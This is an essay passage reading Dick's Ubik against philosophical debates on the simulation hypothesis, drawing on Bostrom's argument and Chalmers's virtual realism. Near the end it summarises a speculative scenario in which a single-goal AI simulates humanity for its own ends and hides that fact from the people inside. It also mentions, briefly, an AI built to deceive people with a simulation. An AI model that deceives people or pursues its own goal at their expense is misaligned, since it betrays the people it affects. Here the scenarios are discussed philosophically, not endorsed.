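Lem thinks looking for a culprit is a mistake. He sees the decay in Dick's novels as entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down. A business rival may have planted the bomb, he argues, but no rival could make time collapse, and cold-pac technology doesn't explain everything either. In his account, Ubik is a "canned Absolute", a cross between the philosophers' idea of an eternal, unchanging order and a handy household gadget. Lem admits there are some grounds for an occult reading, since Jory takes over Ella like a possessing spirit. But he rejects it because he thinks stories about spirits and vampires are worthless, which is more a judgement of taste than an argument from the text.

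Lem is wrong about the deaths, because Jory describes how he caused them. He is much closer to the truth about the decay. Ella tells Chip that half-lifers "diminish constantly anyhow" and that Jory "only speeds it up". Without Jory, Chip would still grow cold and die, only later. As he feels the heat leave his body on the stairs, he thinks, "This is the destiny of the universe." Lem's account also fits the fact that the product Ubik delays the end but doesn't prevent it. But it doesn't explain why things regress into older models instead of falling apart.

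### Is anything behind Jory and Ella?

Most of this evidence is compatible with any of these views, which differ mainly over whether anything lies behind Jory and Ella. Chip is sure that nothing does. In chapter 15 he thinks, "Behind Jory there is nothing; he is the end," and in the next chapter he tells Ella that there is no one behind her either. She objects to being called an "entity" but agrees. Fitting reads these lines as rejecting the idea that a hidden meaning lies beyond the visible world.

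Chip is not much of an authority, though. He has already wrongly suspected three people, and his only evidence now is a talk with Jory, a habitual deceiver, and a short taxi ride. Ella is better informed, but she is inside half-life too. A minute later she tells him that Jory's family pays the bills, so in an ordinary sense they are behind Jory. At most, Chip can be right that no higher power gives Jory and Ella their orders.

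The speaker of the last epigraph claims to have made the worlds and the lives in them, and says, "They go as I say, they do as I tell them." If this is true, Jory and Ella are both its creatures. So is Runciter, since the epigraph heads a chapter set entirely in the outer world. But no character hears these words, and nothing in the plot depends on them. They also follow sixteen advertisements for Ubik, which is presented as a salad dressing in one and a bank in another. The last epigraph is the only one with nothing to sell, but that seems easier to explain than why it should be trusted more than the others. The story gives more support to Chip.

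The epigraph is literally true only of Dick, who created these lives and places and moves the characters around. Davis quotes a later essay in which Dick calls the creation of whole universes "an astonishing power" and says he does it himself. But he doesn't seem to have planned this one. In an interview on Philip K. Dick Fans, he said he got about twelve pages into *Ubik*, ran out of ideas and wrote whatever came into his mind, and that he was "as surprised as anybody as to what came out".

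## The novel in arguments about simulated and virtual worlds

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The half-life world depends on frozen brains lying close together, not on a computer. But Chip faces the problem that philosophers discuss in connection with the hypothesis, because he has to work out from the inside what kind of world he is in. *Ubik* has played little direct part in the debate, whose leading writers tend to mention Dick only in general, if at all.

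### Who cites *Ubik*

The current debate began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first sentence of his *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) refers to "many works of science fiction", but the paper names neither Dick nor *Ubik*. His later *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) doesn't name them either. A list of simulation stories on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, gives titles for other writers, such as Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron III*, but includes only "many stories by Philip K. Dick" without saying which.

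The philosopher David Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a web supplement to his 2022 book, has two entries that discuss fiction, though neither mentions Dick. One is a short history of the terms "virtual world" and "virtual reality". It covers the philosopher Susanne Langer, who applied "virtual world" to fiction and poetry, and Damien Broderick's 1982 novel *The Judas Mandala*. The other asks whether novels could be sceptical scenarios, situations that would feel just like ordinary life but in which most of our beliefs would be false.

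*Ubik* appears in *Philosophers' Science Fiction / Speculative Fiction Recommendations* (Schwitzgebel 2016), which collected ten favourites from each of 48 philosophers. Eleven of them chose something by Dick, as many as chose Ted Chiang and two fewer than chose Ursula K. Le Guin. Only Ross Cameron picked *Ubik*, because in it "it's not clear what is real, if anything." The simulation hypothesis, by contrast, specifies what is real. Stephen Clark recommended Dick's earlier *Time Out of Joint* for its portrayal of a life in which everything is fake. Chalmers also took part but did not recommend Dick. In literary criticism, Šešlak explicitly links *Ubik* to virtual worlds by describing half-life as a virtual reality.

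### The speech in Metz

On 24 September 1977, eight years after *Ubik*, Dick gave a speech called "If You Find This World Bad, You Should See Some of the Others" at a science fiction festival in Metz, France. He told the audience that we live in "a computer-programmed reality", according to Open Culture's *Philip K. Dick Theorizes The Matrix in 1977*. He said our only clue comes when a variable changes and something in our reality alters with it. We feel this as déjà vu, he said, and another world branches off. CNRS Images' *Philip K. Dick, a landmark conference* reports that his mysticism took the audience aback.

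The speech fits Pat Conley better than it fits half-life, because only her changes alter people's memories along with the world. Dick also said he remembered a different present life, much as Runciter briefly remembers having retired. According to Open Culture, Dick singled out *The Man in the High Castle* and *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said* as literally true.

His evidence was his own memories and visions, which nobody else could check. Bostrom's argument doesn't need any strange experiences.

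### Counting minds

Bostrom starts from civilisations like ours and asks how many reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics allows. Such a civilisation could simulate the whole mental history of its ancestors. If a suitable program would be conscious, as he assumes, the simulated ancestors would have experiences like ours. The fraction of all people with such experiences who are simulated is then:

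f = (fP × fI × N) / (fP × fI × N + 1)

Here fP is the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, fI is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The 1 stands for the original, unsimulated history.

For example, if one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then fP × fI × N is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f is 100/101, or about 99%. If each ran only 10,000, f would be 50%.

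Bostrom expects that civilisations interested in simulating their ancestors would run an enormous number of simulations. He estimates that simulating all of human history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² every second. If so, simulated people can be a small fraction of all people only if almost no civilisations ever run such simulations. He therefore concludes that one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage, almost none of those that do run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one.

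Bostrom doesn't say which of the three propositions is true. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among them. According to Harris in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Bostrom put the probability of the simulation hypothesis at about 20% in 2005, and Chalmers put it at about 25% in 2022.

Half-life gives very different numbers, because a computer can run the same history a million times but each dead body supplies only one half-lifer. If everyone lived for 70 years and then had one year of waking half-life, roughly the allowance in Dick's earlier novella, half-life would make up 1/71 of conscious time, or about 1.4%. For that share to reach 99%, each half-life would have to last 6,930 years. Counting the dreams between visits would raise the share, but probably not to 99%.

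Chip has apparently walked away from a bomb in a closed room, and a narrower count, limited to people with that experience, might have helped him. If such bombs killed nine people in ten, and the dead all went into cold-pac believing that they had survived, nine out of ten people with Chip's experience would be in half-life. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers reasons the same way about a zoo. A visitor who knows that nine out of ten apparent zebras are holograms should be 90% confident of seeing a hologram, even when the zebra is real. But Chip doesn't know how many half-lifers fail to notice their own deaths, and at least one, Ella, knows that she is dead.

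Half-lifers also have biological brains, which makes them more like brains in vats than like simulated people. In that thought experiment, someone keeps a living brain in a tank and feeds it false signals. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024) distinguishes biological brains connected to a simulation from "pure sims", whose brains are part of the program. Chalmers thinks Bostrom's argument mainly supports the possibility that we are pure sims, because they are probably easier to produce in large numbers. Bostrom agrees that a few brains in vats somewhere in the universe would give us no reason for serious doubt.

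### Glitches and messages

Chip's case therefore rests on anomalies, which Bostrom distrusts as evidence. He says people would report "glitches" even in an unsimulated world, because they hallucinate, misremember and lie. Simulators advanced enough to create conscious people could also hide any real glitch, if necessary by editing the brains of those who saw it.

The first objection has little force in *Ubik*, because several people witness the same anomalies. The second depends on a competent host, but Jory can't even hold his world in 1992 and shows no sign of being able to edit his victims' memories. Chip can learn a lot from the decay only because Jory is bad at maintaining the half-life world. If it had been stable, he could have inferred very little from that.

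Bostrom describes one observation that would settle whether we live in a simulation, a window that pops up with the text "YOU ARE LIVING IN A COMPUTER SIMULATION". The crayon graffiti on the men's room wall is a similar message, and it shows a weakness in his example. Such a message proves that somebody can interfere with the world from outside its usual rules, but the sender might be mistaken or lying. Runciter is right that the group is dead but wrong about Pat, and his messages look equally official in both cases.

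Bostrom also advises against looking for decisive proof, because simulators who want to know how ordinary civilisations develop might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants had found out they were in one. That danger depends on what the host wants. Jory wants food, and he keeps the hotel going for a man who knows it is fake.

### Jory's economical scenery

Bostrom argues that a simulation needs only enough detail to ensure that the people in it "don't notice any irregularities", so it doesn't have to reproduce a whole universe in full. It can leave out the inside of the Earth, show distant stars only roughly, and fill in the microscopic world when someone looks through a microscope. In his later answers he compares this with video games, which draw only what a player can see.

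Jory saves effort in the same way, building only as much scenery as his victims need. The doctor he makes vanish resembles what Bostrom calls "shadow-people", figures with just enough detail to fool fully simulated people. Bostrom isn't sure that shadow-people would take much less computing power to simulate than real people, or that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious, but Jory's figures only have to pass as human briefly.

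Jory fails Bostrom's test because everyone notices the irregularities. A posthuman simulator could also go back a few seconds and run the scene again, which Jory cannot do.

Philosophers disagree about how small such a world could be. Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the survey, imagines a simulation of a single city, where travellers cease to exist at the edge and reappear later with false memories of having been away. Chalmers argues that someone who returns to New York remembering San Francisco in detail must have got the details from somewhere, most obviously from a detailed simulation of San Francisco. Telephone and video calls raise the same difficulty, so the simulation would have to cover most of the Earth. He still allows at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one.

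This argument doesn't apply to the half-life world. Jory's victims remember New York because they lived there, so he has to invent only what they will meet next. That makes a small world much easier to run, though travel, such as Chip's flight from New York, still takes him effort. Schwitzgebel's city lacks this advantage because its people have never lived anywhere else.

### Three claims about living in a simulation

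Chalmers argues that we can't know we are not in a lifelong simulation, that the objects in one would be real, and that we could live a good life there. *Ubik* is a hard test for all three claims because its world decays and Jory, who creates that world, feeds on the life force of the people in it.

Chalmers calls the first claim simulation realism. It applies his more general view, virtual realism, to lifelong simulations. Virtual realism holds that the objects in virtual reality are real digital objects. He argues that physics describes the structure of things and the roles they play. On this view, a photon is whatever plays the role of a photon, so if patterns of bits play that role, photons are patterns of bits and are just as real.

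The half-life world may count as virtual even though it isn't made of bits. In his *Online Appendices*, Chalmers says that *Dungeons & Dragons* involves something akin to a virtual world, although that world exists only in the players' notebooks, props and memories. He also grants dream events a limited, mind-dependent reality. By that standard, Chip's LaSalle is real enough, since he can drive it. Its regression into a Ford doesn't refute this, because ordinary cars also fall apart and the Ford is as real as the LaSalle was.

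Chalmers holds that people in a perfect simulation have mostly true beliefs, because those beliefs are about the simulated world they live in. But Chip has spent his life in the outer world and only a few days in half-life. When he thinks he is back in New York, he means the city he left for the Moon, and he is not there. He also wrongly believes that he is alive, that Runciter is dead and that the man who looks like Don Denny is Denny. For someone who has just arrived, then, half-life is a sceptical scenario about most of the things that matter to him.

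Chalmers could accept all this, because his claim concerns people who have always lived in a simulation. He also distinguishes deception about particular facts from deception about everything. Susan Schneider, another critic, imagines an AI that builds a simulation to fool us, and he replies that an AI could intend to deceive us without succeeding. Jory deceives Chip about Denny, as an impostor might in any world, but he does not deceive him about whether there is a staircase.

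Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, think some simulations remain sceptical scenarios even for lifelong inhabitants. They consider two theories of consciousness. Panpsychism treats consciousness, or its ingredients, as a basic feature of the physical world, like mass. Panqualityism holds that qualities such as greenness are in the grass itself. They argue that if either theory is true, a digital computer may only imitate these features, and we could live in a simulation only if we were real brains connected to it.

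That would make it unlikely that we are in a simulation, because few advanced civilisations would have a reason to keep huge numbers of brains in vats living lives as dull or painful as many of ours. Such a brain would also be badly deceived, since it would believe that the other people in its world have feelings when they might have none. Summers and Arvan conclude that Chalmers is "half-right and half-wrong". "Jones sees the red sign" could be true of the structure of the simulation and false about what Jones experiences. They don't claim that either theory of consciousness is correct, so their objection is only as strong as those theories.

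*Ubik* reaches a similar result without them. Chip's colleagues have real brains and real experiences until Jory eats them. The doctor who takes Chip's blood pressure has no brain in any casket. Any mind behind the doctor's behavior is presumably Jory's, so Chip correctly believes that someone is holding his arm but misidentifies who it is.

The second claim holds up best. When Runciter finds Joe Chip's face on his money in the moratorium, he has no test that would prove he is not in half-life. Christopher Peacocke objects to Chalmers that a person who really sees a cube has evidence that a simulated person lacks, and can therefore know that the world is not simulated. Chip could have made the same argument about his hotel room in Zürich. Chalmers answers that such evidence is no longer enough once simulation is a serious possibility, and he relies on Bostrom's argument to show that it is.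 In Runciter's world, the moratoriums make half-life a serious possibility, because everybody knows that it exists.

Chalmers's third claim is only that a virtual world *can* support a good life, and he grants that some would not. He is also tempted by the view that a simulated world is roughly as good as an unsimulated one with the same structure and the same minds in it. On that view, the half-life world can be terrible without counting against simulation itself, because a real Des Moines in which a boy ate people would be terrible too.

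Chalmers's exchange with Grace Helton is more useful for judging half-life. Helton argues that a simulation with only one conscious person in it would be very bad for that person, because they would have no knowledge of other minds. Chalmers agrees that it would be bad, but thinks the main loss would be the other minds themselves. Half-life does well by this measure at first. Ella has neighbours whose thoughts mingle with hers, a husband who visits and a say in running the firm. Chip's part of half-life gets emptier with every death, until the last colleague he confides in turns out to be Jory.

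### A simulator that wants information

Miller and Turchin's *Our Reality* (2025) also describes a host that uses its inhabitants for its own ends. They suggest that we are being simulated by a "paperclip maximizer", a stock example of an AI that devotes everything it can get to one arbitrary goal. This AI expects to meet rival AIs as it spreads through space, so it simulates vast numbers of civilisations to see what kinds of AI they build. To save computing power, it fakes most of the cosmos and most of history, and many of the people may not be conscious.

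Miller and Turchin mention neither Dick nor *Ubik*, but their simulator has much in common with Jory. It bears us no particular malice, it needs something from us, and it puts little detail into our surroundings. Unlike Jory, it needs information, which would be less useful if we behaved unnaturally, so it has a reason to keep us from finding out that we are simulated.

For that reason, Chip's kind of evidence would be hard to find. Miller and Turchin expect glitches, because a simulation would take shortcuts to save computing power, but they predict that the people building AI won't notice any that would affect their work. This prediction is hard to test, because those people would also notice nothing if there were no glitches. Miller and Turchin list several ways they might be wrong, including the possibility that such an efficient simulation would contain no conscious observers, in which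 case anyone conscious could not be in one.

A follow-up, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, is a letter asking the AI that supposedly runs our world to keep it running. Such a letter would be of little use to Chip, because Jory is already willing to maintain the hotel as long as it contains someone he can eat.
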